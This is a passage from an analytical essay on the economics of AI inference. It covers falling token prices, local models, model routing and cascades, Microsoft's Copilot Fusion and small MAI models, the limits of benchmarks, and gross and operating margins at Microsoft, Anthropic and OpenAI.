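| Revenue | $190 million | $275 million |
| Revenue per million tokens | $1.90 | $2.75 |

The company halves both prices, but its revenue per token still rises by 45% because customers moved to the expensive model. A larger share of output tokens would have a similar effect, as would a move from flat fees to usage-based billing. Microsoft's statement is therefore consistent with the studies of price decline. It is evidence against the idea that all customers are taking the savings and settling for good-enough models. If a shift towards more expensive models explains the rise, many customers decided that the extra capability was worth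 paying for.

Averages can also mislead in the other direction. The average price of a million tokens at the major providers fell from about $10 to $2.50 in a year, according to data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, reported in Backlist's *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million* (2026). Some of that drop is a real fall in prices, but a firm can also lower its average price per token by switching from chats to agents, because discounted stored context makes up much of what agents use. The firm may still spend more per session, since a chat of 1,000 tokens at $10 per million costs one cent, while an agent session of 1 million tokens at $2.50 per million costs $2.50.

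### Running models on the user's own computer

Nadella also hopes for "unmetered" intelligence on personal computers. A model that runs on the user's laptop needs no data center, and the user pays for the hardware and electricity. The vendor's marginal cost therefore goes back to almost nothing, and the vendor has no reason to count tokens.

The electricity for running a model on a laptop is cheap. A laptop that draws an extra 50 watts while generating 20 tokens a second would take about 14 hours to produce a million tokens and use about 10 cents of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The hardware costs more. If a machine with enough memory costs an extra $500 and lasts 1,000 working days, it adds 50 cents a day, which is $10 per million tokens for someone who generates 50,000 tokens a day and $1 for someone who generates 500,000.

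For light users, unmetered tokens may cost more than metered ones, because a laptop can't spread its costs over a batch of users and is idle most of the time. But most of the cost is upfront. Once the user has bought the machine, another question costs a fraction of a cent, so the old reasons for flat fees and free versions apply again.

Running a model on the user's own device suits short tasks such as summarizing an email, which a small model can do. It is much less useful for agents. A laptop's memory limits the size of the model and the length of the context, and at 20 tokens a second the user would wait almost an hour and a half for an answer of 100,000 tokens. The work that accounts for most of OpenAI's or Uber's bill would stay in the data center.

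### Whether the cost of inference will fade

For a fixed task, Altman's prediction is holding up. The price of the same ability is falling at least severalfold a year on most of the benchmarks, and newer models can reach the same result with fewer tokens. If the cost of a task falls fivefold a year, one that costs $1 in tokens today will cost less than a cent in three years, leaving the firm with mainly the expense of checking the result.

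Bills have risen even as token prices have fallen, because each person uses far more tokens and often chooses newer models. Usage at OpenAI can't keep doubling every month for long, since twelve more doublings would take its median researcher from $2,400 to nearly $10 million a day. But much slower growth is enough to keep inference bills from shrinking, and the rate needed depends on which models a firm buys. If a firm stays with a fixed level of ability and prices fall fivefold a year, its bill will shrink unless it uses at least five times as many tokens each year. If it buys a new mid-tier model every year and prices fall at the rate Du found, 56% more tokens each year will keep its bill from shrinking.

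## Whether cheaper systems deliver the same outcomes

A firm that doesn't need more capable AI benefits fully from falling prices, as long as the cheaper system still does the work adequately. Nadella claims that cheaper systems can do many well-defined business tasks, and that extra capability brings only a small return on them. Most of the figures behind this claim come from Microsoft, which usually chose both the tests and the systems used for comparison.

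### Four ways to use less of a frontier model

A firm can tune a small model by training it further on examples of one job. A freight company might collect 20,000 delivery notes that a frontier model read correctly and train a small model to read them the same way. The small model only has to do that job, so it can be much cheaper to run. In *LoRA Land*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tuned ten small models on each of 31 tasks, and the tuned models beat GPT-4 by ten points on average. However, GPT-4 was not tuned for these tasks, and the study came from Predibase, a company that sold tuning.

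Routing predicts which model each request needs, without changing the models themselves. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers on votes from a website where people compare two anonymous answers. The router estimates how likely the stronger model is to give the better answer, and uses that model only when the likelihood is above a set threshold. Keeping 95% of GPT-4's performance cost 85% less than using GPT-4 for every request on a test of conversation, 45% less on general knowledge and 35% less on school mathematics. If GPT-4 gets 80 of 100 questions right, 95% of its performance is 76, which means four more wrong answers. On the knowledge questions, the routers chose between models no better than chance until the researchers added about 1,500 similar questions to the training data. A firm with unusual tasks would probably need to add its own examples.

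Several models can also work on the same request. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, built cascades from 12 commercial models, using a small model to score each answer and determine whether to accept it or try the next model. The cascade matched the best single model at 98% lower cost on news headlines about gold (the figure usually quoted), 73% lower on legal texts and 59% lower on reading comprehension. Another approach merges answers from different models into one. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that merging several answers from the single best model did better, by 6.6 points on a test of instruction following, because weaker models reduced the quality of the mixture.

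Decision engines return a probability for each permitted answer instead of generating text. Microsoft released one, Decision-1, in October. According to an October 2026 post on PyTorchKR, a Korean developer forum, it costs 4.2 cents per million input tokens and nothing for output. At that price, a dollar pays to sort about 24,000 messages of 1,000 tokens each.

Jaloza (2026) announced in *Microsoft-Decision-1* that Microsoft's Decision-1 model outperformed both language models and other decision models. It came first on 36 benchmarks that Microsoft selected, with an average accuracy of 83.5% against 82.3% for Jev, the product that started this category. But according to the forum post, Decision-1 came seventh of 14 comparable models on JevBench, an independent leaderboard, a day after the launch, with 70.8 points against 77.1 for Jev.

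An accuracy of 83.5% means about one wrong answer in six, which would be far too many for a bank that sorts fraud reports. The bank can reduce this problem by accepting a label when the engine gives it a 98% probability and sending everything else to a larger model. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that labels given 98% are right 98% of the time. Decision-1 ranked third on calibration in Microsoft's own tests. Microsoft also offers it as a judge of other models' work (Kim and Qardahji, 2026, *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations*). A cheap judge lowers the cost of checking, at least for questions with a short, fixed answer.

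### Copilot Fusion

GitHub's Copilot Fusion is the best documented of Microsoft's cases because an outside company has tested it. It handles each coding request with one of three procedures, which GitHub (2026) calls single, cascade and critique. In single, one model does the whole task. In cascade, an efficient model makes a first attempt, and a stronger model starts over if a judge rejects that attempt. In critique, one model writes a draft, a second reviews it and the first revises it. The user chooses only an effort level, the highest being Max.

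On Microsoft's earnings call of 28 October, Nadella said that Fusion delivered frontier-level quality at "up to 77% lower cost", but he didn't say what he was comparing it with. Published comparisons range from 36% to 88% lower cost. The first three below come from GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* and are for Fusion's predecessor. The October result comes from Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026), the November results from a later GitHub (2026) announcement, and the December result from 凤凰网's *GitHub Copilot Fusion登顶AI编程智能体榜，任务成本最高降67%* (2026).

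| Test | Compared with | Difference in score | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.1 (predecessor) | Claude Opus 5 | +4.9 points | 67% |
| DeepSWE (predecessor) | Claude Opus 5 | −1.5 points | 36% |
| CheckpointBench (predecessor) | Claude Opus 5 | −0.1 points | 65% |
| Coding Agent Index, October | Claude Opus 5.5 | −2 points | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1, November | Claude Opus 5.5 | +5.4 points | 57% |
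| Terminal-Bench 4.1, November | Claude Fable 5.2 | +5.4 points | 88% |
| Coding Agent Index, December | Claude Opus 5.5 | ahead | 67% |

The two November rows describe the same performance by Fusion. The saving rises from 57% to 88% because Fable 5.2 cost about 3.6 times as much as Opus 5.5 on this test. A customer who already uses Opus 5.5 can't save 88%, and one who uses a cheaper model might save nothing.

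The predecessor's results probably overstate its performance a little, because GitHub tuned it repeatedly on the same three benchmarks and reported the best configuration it found. The saving was smallest on DeepSWE, which GitHub describes as the more demanding test, with tasks involving large codebases. This is to be expected, since a cheap model's draft is more often wasted on hard tasks.

Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models and agents, ran the October test itself. Its Coding Agent Index averages three benchmarks, which test whether a project's maintainer would merge the agent's change, how well the agent completes tasks in a computer terminal, and how well it answers questions about a codebase. Fusion Max scored 60 at $5.59 per task. Opus 5.5 at its highest setting, in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 62 at $11.42 per task.

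Fusion also used about half as many tokens, so its average cost per token was about the same as when Opus 5.5 ran alone. Most of the October saving therefore came from using fewer tokens rather than cheaper ones. Copilot's harness may explain some of that reduction, since the test changed the harness along with the models. A run of Opus 5.5 alone inside Copilot would separate the two effects. Every system had the same tools and limits in the tests of Fusion's predecessor, so those tests are better evidence that combining models itself saves money.

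Some differences between tasks also don't show in the overall index. Fusion led slightly in the terminal, with 71, but scored 51 on mergeable code, where Opus 5.5 scored 56. If one treats these scores as success rates and uses the average costs from the whole index, Fusion produces a mergeable change for less money only when reviewing an attempt costs less than about $54, or 32 minutes of a developer's time at $100 an hour. Fusion is therefore clearly the better buy for small changes that take five minutes to review, while Opus 5.5 is the better buy for a change that takes an hour.

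By December, Fusion Max led a revised version of the index with 60 points, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 59 and Fable 5.2, in Claude Code, with 58. According to 凤凰网, Fusion cost $4.13 per task and Opus 5.5 cost $12.61, which is the source of Nadella's later figure of "up to 67%". A lead of one or two points could disappear on another run, and GitHub has published an analysis of how much results on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench vary between identical runs. But matching the leaders at a third of the cost of Opus 5.5 is a strong result even if the order changes.

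The coding company Cognition got results similar to Microsoft's with a rival product, Devin Fusion, which combined Opus 5.5 with a smaller OpenAI model. In October, Devin Fusion scored 62 at $8.00 per task, the same score as Opus 5.5 by itself for 30% less.

All of these systems can still use frontier models. In the October test, Fusion Max could choose Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its success is good evidence that a frontier model doesn't have to do every part of a task, but it is no evidence that a firm could get the same results without frontier models, which would be possible if the tasks were saturated.

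A customer's savings also depend on its developers' habits. An AT&T engineer quoted by GitHub says developers used to pick a powerful model for a complex task and forget to switch back. Fusion saves such a company money on easy tasks even if it chooses models no better than a careful developer would. Part of the saving is temporary, because GitHub bills each model at its standard rate but took 30% off for a limited time at launch.

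### Small models in Microsoft's own products

MAI-Code-1-Flash is a small coding model that Microsoft launched in June. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) reports that developers accepted about 10% more of its code than of code from GPT-5.4 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, and that it used about 10% fewer tokens. These results come from many developers doing real work, which makes them better evidence than a benchmark. But because both rivals are also small models, the comparison shows that Microsoft built a good small model without showing whether developers would have done better with a large one.

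Some of the measures are also ambiguous. *MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026), from Microsoft's code editor VS Code, reports that developers who used the model sent about 5% more requests than those who used Haiku 4.5, and counts this as higher engagement. More requests could also mean that developers had to correct more mistakes. Developers who used the model were also more likely to return after several days, which is more convincing. VS Code describes the model's role as "simple coding tasks".

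The Excel case comes closer to testing Nadella's claim because it includes a comparison with a frontier model. Microsoft trained the same small model further in a practice version of Excel, and reports that it is on a par with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 "for the most common tasks". The small model runs on older chips, which helps Microsoft because it is short of new ones. Microsoft bases its claim of equal quality on user feedback, and gives no scores, number of users or list of the tasks.

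User feedback is a reasonable test of a chart, since a user can see whether it looks right, but it is a weaker test of a formula. If someone asks for total sales by region and the model leaves out the last row of data, the user may see a plausible number and approve it. Two models can therefore get the same ratings even if one makes twice as many such errors. Common tasks are also likely to be easier, so equal ratings on them don't measure how well the small model handles complicated financial modeling.

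Microsoft reports savings on its own computing for images and voice. Suleyman wrote in July that MAI-Image-2.5-Flash cut GPU costs in PowerPoint by up to 84% compared with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. He also wrote that MAI-Voice-2-Flash cut GPU costs in Microsoft's call center software by up to 89%, but he named no model for comparison and gave no measure of quality. Some evidence on image quality comes from OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, where users saved 26% more of their edits with the new model.

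"Up to" describes the best case without showing how common it is. Suppose all requests used to cost the same, and now a tenth cost 84% less and the rest cost 20% less. The average saving is 26%, but "up to 84%" would be as accurate here as it would be if every request cost 84% less. A buyer needs to know the average saving over a normal month's work, which Microsoft hasn't published for either product.

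### Half the cost in July, 18% less in October

Microsoft has given two cost figures for its security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, and the second looks much worse than the first. In July, Suleyman wrote that a system built around the model beat Anthropic's Mythos by 12 percentage points at half the cost on CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce known flaws in real software. In October, Nadella said on the Microsoft call that the model ran over 40% of the scans in the company's code scanner, at 18% lower cost per scan.

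The figures measure different things. The July figure compares the system with Mythos, a much larger model, while the October figure compares it with something Nadella didn't name. That was presumably whatever the scanner would otherwise have used, which may have been cheaper than Mythos. The July test also used known flaws, whereas in a real scan the scanner has to read all the code, much of which has no serious flaw.

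It isn't clear which scans the 18% refers to. Suppose all scans used to cost the same. If the 18% covers only the 40% of scans that MAI-Cyber runs, the average scan became about 7% cheaper. If it is the average over all scans, the scans that moved to MAI-Cyber became about 45% cheaper, which is close to the July result.

Neither reading gives the cost of finding a flaw. If scans cost 18% less but find 20% fewer flaws, each flaw found costs slightly more than before, and the firm misses more flaws. Readers could compare the October figure with an outcome only if Microsoft published how many real flaws the scanner finds with each model.

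The July system also relied on a larger model. Suleyman says the small model handles up to 90% of tasks and the system keeps GPT-5.4 for the hardest 10%. So the two models achieved the 12-point lead together, and Microsoft hasn't said how the small model performs by itself.

### Customers' own tasks

Nadella's main example from outside Microsoft is a system at Unilever that processes trade claims, which retailers file to collect money a manufacturer promised them, for example for running a promotion. Unilever and Microsoft began with a frontier model, built a benchmark, and collected claims along with records of the model's work. They then tuned open-weight models until these did about as well as the frontier model on the benchmark, "at a fraction of the cost".

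This task is a good candidate for a small model because the claims are repetitive and someone can check each one against the agreement with the retailer. But Nadella doesn't give the accuracy, the costs or the number of claims. The team that tuned the models also built the benchmark, so one would expect a close match unless they kept some claims aside for the final test. Verdict reports that Unilever was an early customer of Microsoft's Frontier Co., so both companies have some interest in a good result. The example would be much stronger if Unilever published how often it had to reverse a payment before and after the change.

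Microsoft AI's *microsoft frontier tuning* quotes another customer, which tuned a small Microsoft model, MAI Code 2 Flash, on its past corrections for MISRA, a set of rules for safety-critical code. In cases where frontier models' fixes had needed human rework, the tuned model's fixes were ready to merge 44% of the time, at less than a tenth of the cost.

The result is impressive, but the sample contains only problems that the frontier models failed to fix. Suppose those models fix 70 of 100 problems and the tuned model fixes about 13 of the other 30. The tuned model would have to fix more than about 57 of the first 70 to be better overall, and nobody has said how many it would fix. If it fixes fewer, the company should use it as a second attempt when the frontier model fails. In either case, the tuned model learned something about this company's code that the more capable models lacked,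 which supports Nadella's view that a firm's own data can matter more than general capability.

### How far open-weight models trail

A firm that wants to own its tuned model has to start from an open-weight model, so the quality of those models matters. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its general Intelligence Index in October. In the new version, the best closed model, Opus 5.5, scored 58, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, although Kimi's developer had not yet released the weights. The gap was 12 points, up from 3 in the previous version.

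The gap widened because Artificial Analysis had changed its index, adding harder tests and, for the first time, using private questions or answers for most of it. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or by accident, and private tests remove that advantage. Harder tasks could also widen the gap without such tuning, by separating models that had all done well on the old ones. Since both changes happened at once, the size of each effect is unknown. Either way, a firm that chose an open-weight model because it was only 3 points behind would have underestimated the difference on new and difficult work.

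Customers seem to be buying both kinds of model. Microsoft said in October that revenue from open-source models on Foundry had grown tenfold in a year, while its average revenue per token also rose.

### Failures too rare for the test

Even a fair benchmark can miss the most expensive errors. If a firm tests a small model on 300 claims and finds no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. On 100,000 claims a year, that would be 1,000 serious mistakes. If the small model saves 20 cents a claim, or $20,000 a year, mistakes at that rate would wipe out the saving if they cost an average of $20 each.

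The frontier model may make such mistakes too, so only the difference between its error rate and the cheaper system's matters. But a firm needs about 3,000 claims without a serious mistake to be confident that the rate of serious mistakes is below 0.1%, and somebody has to check every claim. For a task where mistakes are expensive, the test can cost more than several years of savings.

Routing has a related weakness, because some dangerous requests look easy and the router sends them to the small model. A request to change the delivery address, for example, may come from a thief with someone else's password. A firm can add a fixed rule that sends every change of address to a stronger check, whatever the router predicts. The extra checks reduce the saving, and the firm has to think of the rule in advance.

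### Keeping a cheap system up to date

A tuned model needs maintenance because the alternatives keep changing. Two months after launching MAI-Code-1-Flash, Microsoft replaced it with version 1.1 at a 73% lower list price, according to GitHub (2026). MAI-Code-2 followed in November.

Falling prices make tuning harder to justify. If a general model costs 25 cents per request and a firm's tuned model costs 5 cents, a $50,000 round of tuning and testing pays for itself after 250,000 requests. If the general model's price then falls by 73%, to 6.75 cents, the tuned model saves only 1.75 cents per request, and the next $50,000 round takes about 2.9 million requests to pay for itself. The firm could tune a newer, cheaper model instead, but it would have to pay for another round of tuning and testing.

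Evals stay useful longer than tuned models, but they also need updating, because a test that every model passes is no help in choosing between them. A firm with a modest number of requests may do best to write a good eval, skip tuning, and switch to a cheaper general model when one passes.

### Where extra capability adds little

Nadella's claim is best supported for narrow decisions that a firm makes very often, such as sorting messages or choosing a form. The set of answers is fixed, the firm can measure errors on its own data, and the cost is so low that it can afford to send doubtful cases elsewhere. The claim probably also holds for repetitive documents such as trade claims, but the Unilever case provides too little evidence to establish this.

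The claim that cheaper systems deliver the same outcomes is plausible for everyday office work but poorly tested. Microsoft has shown that Excel users rate a small model about as highly as a frontier model on common requests. Nobody has published a comparison of the errors those users missed.

In coding, whether a cheaper system does as well depends on how difficult the task is. Combinations of models match the best single model for much less money on a broad set of tasks, but in October Opus 5.5 kept a clear lead over Fusion on changes that a maintainer would merge. Extra capability still brings a substantial return on difficult work with large codebases, new security flaws or scientific problems. Accordingly, Microsoft keeps frontier models in both Fusion and its security system.

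Nadella may be right that cheaper systems deliver the same outcomes on most tasks, but most of the spending could still go to the tasks where they don't. In the earlier invented example, the small model costs 5 cents per attempt and the frontier model costs 60 cents. A firm that sends 90 of 100 tasks to the small model and the hardest ten to the frontier model spends $4.50 on the 90 and $6 on the ten.

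## What inference has done to software margins

If each request has a real marginal cost, companies that sell inference should keep less of each dollar of revenue than software companies used to. Casado and Bornstein expected this in 2020, while Determined AI thought the costs would fade as the technology matured. Company accounts now provide some evidence, though gross margin, the usual measure, can be misleading.

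### What gross margin leaves out

A cloud company's direct costs include electricity, which rises with each request, and depreciation, which spreads the price of a chip over the years the company expects to use it. Depreciation is the same whether the chip is busy or idle.

If all the costs of the hypothetical data center described earlier count as direct costs, its gross margin is −5% when it is half-empty and 45% when it is full. But one more task costs the owner 10 cents when the data center is half-empty and $2 when it is full, so gross margin is higher when an extra task costs more. A company's gross margin may fall because requests have become more expensive to serve, or because it bought chips before it had customers for them.

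Depreciation also depends on an estimate of how long equipment will last. In July 2022 Microsoft raised its estimate for servers from four years to six, which cut the annual depreciation on a $12,000 server from $3,000 to $2,000.

Finally, gross margin excludes the cost of training. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) lists AI training under research and development, an expense subtracted after gross margin. A run that trains a model to finish tasks in fewer tokens therefore raises gross margin, even if the run costs more than it saves.

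### Microsoft's cloud margin

Microsoft publishes a gross margin for Microsoft Cloud, which includes Azure, the online business versions of Office, its Dynamics business software and part of LinkedIn. The figures before 2026 come from its earlier annual reports.

| Fiscal year ending in June | Microsoft Cloud gross margin |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 70% |
| 2023 | 72% |
| 2024 | 71% |
| 2025 | 69% |
| 2026 | 66% |

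The margin rose in 2023 because of the longer server lives, and would have slipped without that change. It has since fallen by six percentage points. It was 65% in April to June 2026 and 66% in July to September, both lower than a year earlier, and Microsoft expects about 65% for October to December.

In July Microsoft attributed the fall to a shift of sales towards Azure, investment in AI infrastructure, and more use of its products. It said efficiency gains had offset part of the fall. In October it cited only the shift towards Azure, and said the margins of individual products, mainly Azure, had improved.

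A shift in sales towards lower-margin products can lower the average margin without any product becoming less profitable. If Microsoft keeps 60 cents of each dollar of Azure sales and 80 cents of each dollar of office software sales, the average margin is 70% when each makes up half of sales and 68% when Azure makes up 60%. This explanation is compatible with Nadella's argument, since customers are moving towards the product that costs more to deliver.

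The annual accounts list revenue and cost of revenue for each division, which allows a rough check. The Productivity division, which includes Office, LinkedIn and Microsoft 365 Copilot, had a gross margin of 81% in fiscal 2025 and 82% in fiscal 2026. Intelligent Cloud, which includes Azure and GitHub, fell from 62% to 58%. If both divisions had kept their 2025 margins, the shift in sales between them would have lowered their combined margin by about half a percentage point. It fell by 2.3 points, so most of the drop happened inside Intelligent Cloud. Some of the drop there also came from a shift in sales from older server software to Azure.

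Productivity is the more surprising case, because Microsoft had sold over 30 million Copilot seats by July and has to pay for the inference they use. Price rises, premium plans and efficiency gains all helped the division's margin. Microsoft also has an advantage over most software companies, because the intellectual property from its partnerships "is obviously free to us for a long time", as Hood told investors in April. When Copilot runs an OpenAI model, Microsoft therefore pays for the computing but not the markup that a start-up pays on each token. Even so, the division's margin slipped in the April to June quarter as people used Copilot more.

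### What happened when GitHub changed its prices

GitHub Copilot is a real example of AI sold for a flat fee, like the invented company's product. In April, Microsoft (2026) said that growing use of GitHub Copilot was lowering Intelligent Cloud's margin, and partly for that reason forecast a Microsoft Cloud margin of 64% for the next quarter. GitHub began charging by use on 1 June. In July, Microsoft reported that margins had improved through the quarter after the change, and that the Microsoft Cloud margin was 65%.

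The extra point isn't all due to GitHub, since Azure also became more efficient, and Microsoft doesn't publish a separate margin for GitHub Copilot. But the increase is what one would expect if heavy users had been costing more than they paid. Customers also kept using Copilot, and by October the credits they spent on its agent features had more than doubled since the change.

### Why operating margin rose anyway

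Operating margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs, research, sales and administration. Microsoft's operating margin rose slightly, to 50%, in the July–September 2026 quarter. The 2025 column in the table is calculated from Microsoft's reported growth rates.

| Share of revenue | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 31% | 32% |
| Operating expenses | 20% | 18% |
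| Operating margin | 49% | 50% |

Microsoft spent about one cent more of each dollar of revenue on delivering its products, but two cents less on everything else. Revenue grew 19% while operating expenses grew 6%, and the company had fewer employees in June than a year earlier.

This is evidence against the claim that inference has made Microsoft as a whole less profitable. But the improvement came from spreading fixed costs over more revenue, so it doesn't show that marginal cost is unimportant. Spreading fixed costs can outweigh rising delivery costs only while operating expenses grow much more slowly than sales. For October to December, Microsoft expects cost of revenue to grow by 26–27%, revenue by 18–19% and operating expenses by 9%, with operating margin down slightly.

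Brent Thill, an analyst at the bank Jefferies, asked in April why margins were rising if AI was so expensive. Hood replied that Microsoft's AI margins were better than its cloud margins had been at the same stage. She gave no figures, but if she is right, the comparison supports the lesson Nadella drew from Office's move to the cloud.

### Who gets the chips

Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on equipment and buildings from July to September, including about $34 billion on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. The $45.2 billion excludes sites Microsoft rents under operating leases. The company's total cost of revenue for the quarter was about $30 billion.

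Most of this spending has yet to affect gross margin. Writing off $34 billion of equipment evenly over six years adds about $1.4 billion a quarter to Microsoft's costs. If Microsoft bought the same amount every quarter for six years, the charge would reach $34 billion a quarter, or 37% of its current quarterly revenue. Part of that charge would fall outside gross margin because some of the equipment is for research. Revenue has to grow a lot for the margin to stay where it is.

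Microsoft's behavior mostly fits Thompson's argument that opportunity cost is what matters for a company with its own chips. In both July and October, Hood said demand exceeded supply. In the October quarter, engineers found ways to do the same work with fewer chips, and Microsoft used the spare capacity to sell more through Foundry, whose revenue more than tripled in a year. Hood described the benefit as revenue growth "without spending additional costs".

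Nadella told an analyst in October that Microsoft has "one pool" of capacity and allocates it according to demand. He said Microsoft might sell capacity to very large buyers if the price was right, and would otherwise wait for smaller ones. Microsoft would have little reason to wait if it had idle chips.

Microsoft also has to divide its computing capacity between outside customers and its own products. In April Hood listed four uses that compete for new supply: Azure, Microsoft's own applications, research and the replacement of old servers. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Microsoft was so short of capacity that it served Copilot before Azure customers.

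The accounts don't record what that choice costs. Suppose an hour on a chip costs Microsoft $2, an Azure customer would pay $5 for it, and Copilot's subscribers bring in $4. Copilot's gross margin is 50%, but Microsoft would earn a dollar more by renting out the chip. Microsoft may still be right to favor Copilot if letting down subscribers would lose them for good. But when subscribers pay a flat fee, an extra Copilot request brings in nothing and can displace a request that somebody would have paid for. The shortage therefore gives Microsoft a reason to charge for use, whatever the price of electricity, and to make Copilot more efficient. Copilot's throughput rose by over 50% in the October quarter, so the same work needs a third fewer chips.

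Opportunity cost explains less over a longer period. Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein asked in July what would happen if the industry built too many data centers. Hood replied that Microsoft would slow its purchases of processors, which she called "the driver of COGS", meaning cost of revenue. Processors have short lead times, so Microsoft can adjust its orders as demand changes. The cost of a chip is fixed once Microsoft owns it, but the number of chips it buys depends on how much inference customers want. So over a few years, most of the cost does rise with use, as Nadella says.

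### Anthropic: 32 cents, then 80

Anthropic's prospectus for its November 2026 stock market listing gives a closer look at a company that mainly sells tokens. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that about 79% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage-based charges and the rest from subscriptions. The third-quarter figures also come from Sacra, and the second-quarter cost comes from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). The first-quarter figure is the nine-month total minus the other two quarters.

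| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | 72 cents |
| April–June | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | 48 cents |
| July–September | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | 58 cents |

These costs include computing for training and research, so subtracting them from revenue doesn't give a gross margin. Anthropic's total computing costs were 48% of revenue in the second quarter, which leaves 52%. The gross margin could be higher than 52%, because it would exclude research computing, or lower, because it would include other costs such as customer support. PitchBook (2026) estimated it at about 44%, but did so before the prospectus was public.

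The changes between quarters are more informative than the levels. From the first quarter to the second, revenue grew by $6.8 billion and computing costs by $2.2 billion, or 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. From the second to the third, revenue grew by $5.4 billion and computing costs by $4.3 billion, or 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

Anthropic appears to have run out of cheap capacity. The amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The short-term computing costs "significantly more" than computing under multi-year contracts. The prospectus doesn't appear to state the size of this premium, but 50% would be enough to explain the whole deterioration.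 At long-term rates the same computing would then have cost $3.3 billion, and computing overall would have taken 48 cents of each dollar of revenue, as in the previous quarter.

Price cuts also contributed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that cheaper new models and contract discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million. Adding that back lowers the 80 cents to 72. Some of the rest is spending on training, which Anthropic may have increased for reasons unrelated to customers. Even so, the two quarters look much like the hypothetical data center before and after it fills up.

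Anthropic is now signing long contracts to replace the expensive computing. According to Rijo, its commitments come to about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September, just over four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Tully calculated from the first version of the prospectus that 70% of Anthropic's major contracts, by value, are non-cancelable.

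These contracts turn a marginal cost back into a fixed one, so the average cost of serving a token falls if demand keeps growing. If demand falls short, Anthropic will have to pay for idle chips, and its margins will be very poor even though serving one more customer will cost it very little.

### OpenAI's costs are partly Microsoft's revenue

OpenAI's finances are harder to interpret. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from capefearadvisors, reports that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 and that the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or about $2.60 in costs for every dollar of revenue.

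That ratio doesn't show that OpenAI loses money on each request, though it has often been used as evidence of this. The $34 billion includes training, research and staff as well as inference. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, as did nearly half of its total costs. We can't calculate a gross margin from these figures because they don't include the total cost of revenue.

Much of OpenAI's inference appears in both its own accounts and Microsoft's. When a ChatGPT user asks a question, the computing is a cost to OpenAI and can be a sale for Microsoft's Azure, at a price that includes Microsoft's margin. On the October call, Gabriela Borges, a Goldman Sachs analyst, put OpenAI at 11% of Microsoft's revenue, or about $10 billion for the quarter. Part of Microsoft's profit on AI therefore depends on a customer that, at least in 2025, was spending far more than it earned.

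### Companies that resell someone else's model

Few application companies that buy tokens from a lab publish their accounts, so it is uncertain how inference affects their margins, but their choices show that its costs matter to them. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, built its Composer 2.5 model on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Sacra notes that open weights give coding companies more control over their inference spending.

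A hypothetical coding editor charges each user $40 a month and spends $24 of that on tokens, for a gross margin of 40%. It then moves 80% of the work to its own tuned model, which costs a quarter as much to run. Its inference cost falls to $9.60 per user and its gross margin rises to 76%, close to the top of the range that Casado and Bornstein gave for ordinary software. The company now has to pay for tuning, and if its rivals do the same, competition will force it to pass much of the saving on to customers.

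A reseller's supplier can become its competitor. Spellbook, which sells contract review to lawyers, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. If a review uses tokens that list for $6 and Anthropic spends $3 on the computing, Anthropic could charge $6 for the review and keep half. Spellbook would make nothing at that price because it would pay $6 for the tokens. Spellbook can switch models to avoid depending on one lab, but it would still pay some lab's markup unless it ran its own model.

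### How far software has moved

The accounts don't give the marginal cost of a request, but they do show how much costs rose for each extra dollar of revenue.

| Seller | Cost per $1 of revenue, previous period | Extra cost per extra $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Productivity, fiscal 2026 | 19 cents | 14 cents |
| Microsoft Intelligent Cloud, fiscal 2026 | 38 cents | 56 cents |
| Anthropic, April–June 2026 | 72 cents | 32 cents |
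| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | 48 cents | 80 cents |

The levels of Microsoft's and Anthropic's figures aren't directly comparable. Microsoft's figures cover cost of revenue, including depreciation but not training, while Anthropic's cover all computing costs and no others.

Growth still raises the margin in office software, much as Shapiro and Varian described. Office software's cost of 14 cents is well above the 1 cent for the hypothetical program with no AI, but much of that comes from LinkedIn, hosting and support. In Intelligent Cloud, growth now lowers the margin. For Anthropic, growth can raise or lower the margin, depending on whether the company has already secured the chips.

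Casado and Bornstein have been more accurate than Determined AI so far. Intelligent Cloud's 58% margin falls within the 50–60% they reported for AI companies, though it is a cloud business, not a start-up. Productivity's 82% is above the range they gave for ordinary software. The five to seven years Determined AI gave run until 2027, and the improvement in Azure's margin slightly supports its view.

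Productivity's cost of revenue would have to rise from $25 billion to $59 billion, with no new revenue, for its margin to fall to Intelligent Cloud's 58%. Agents sold for a flat fee could conceivably raise costs that much, but Microsoft began charging for Cowork by use before most Office customers had become heavy users.

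## Whether outcomes can be measured and priced

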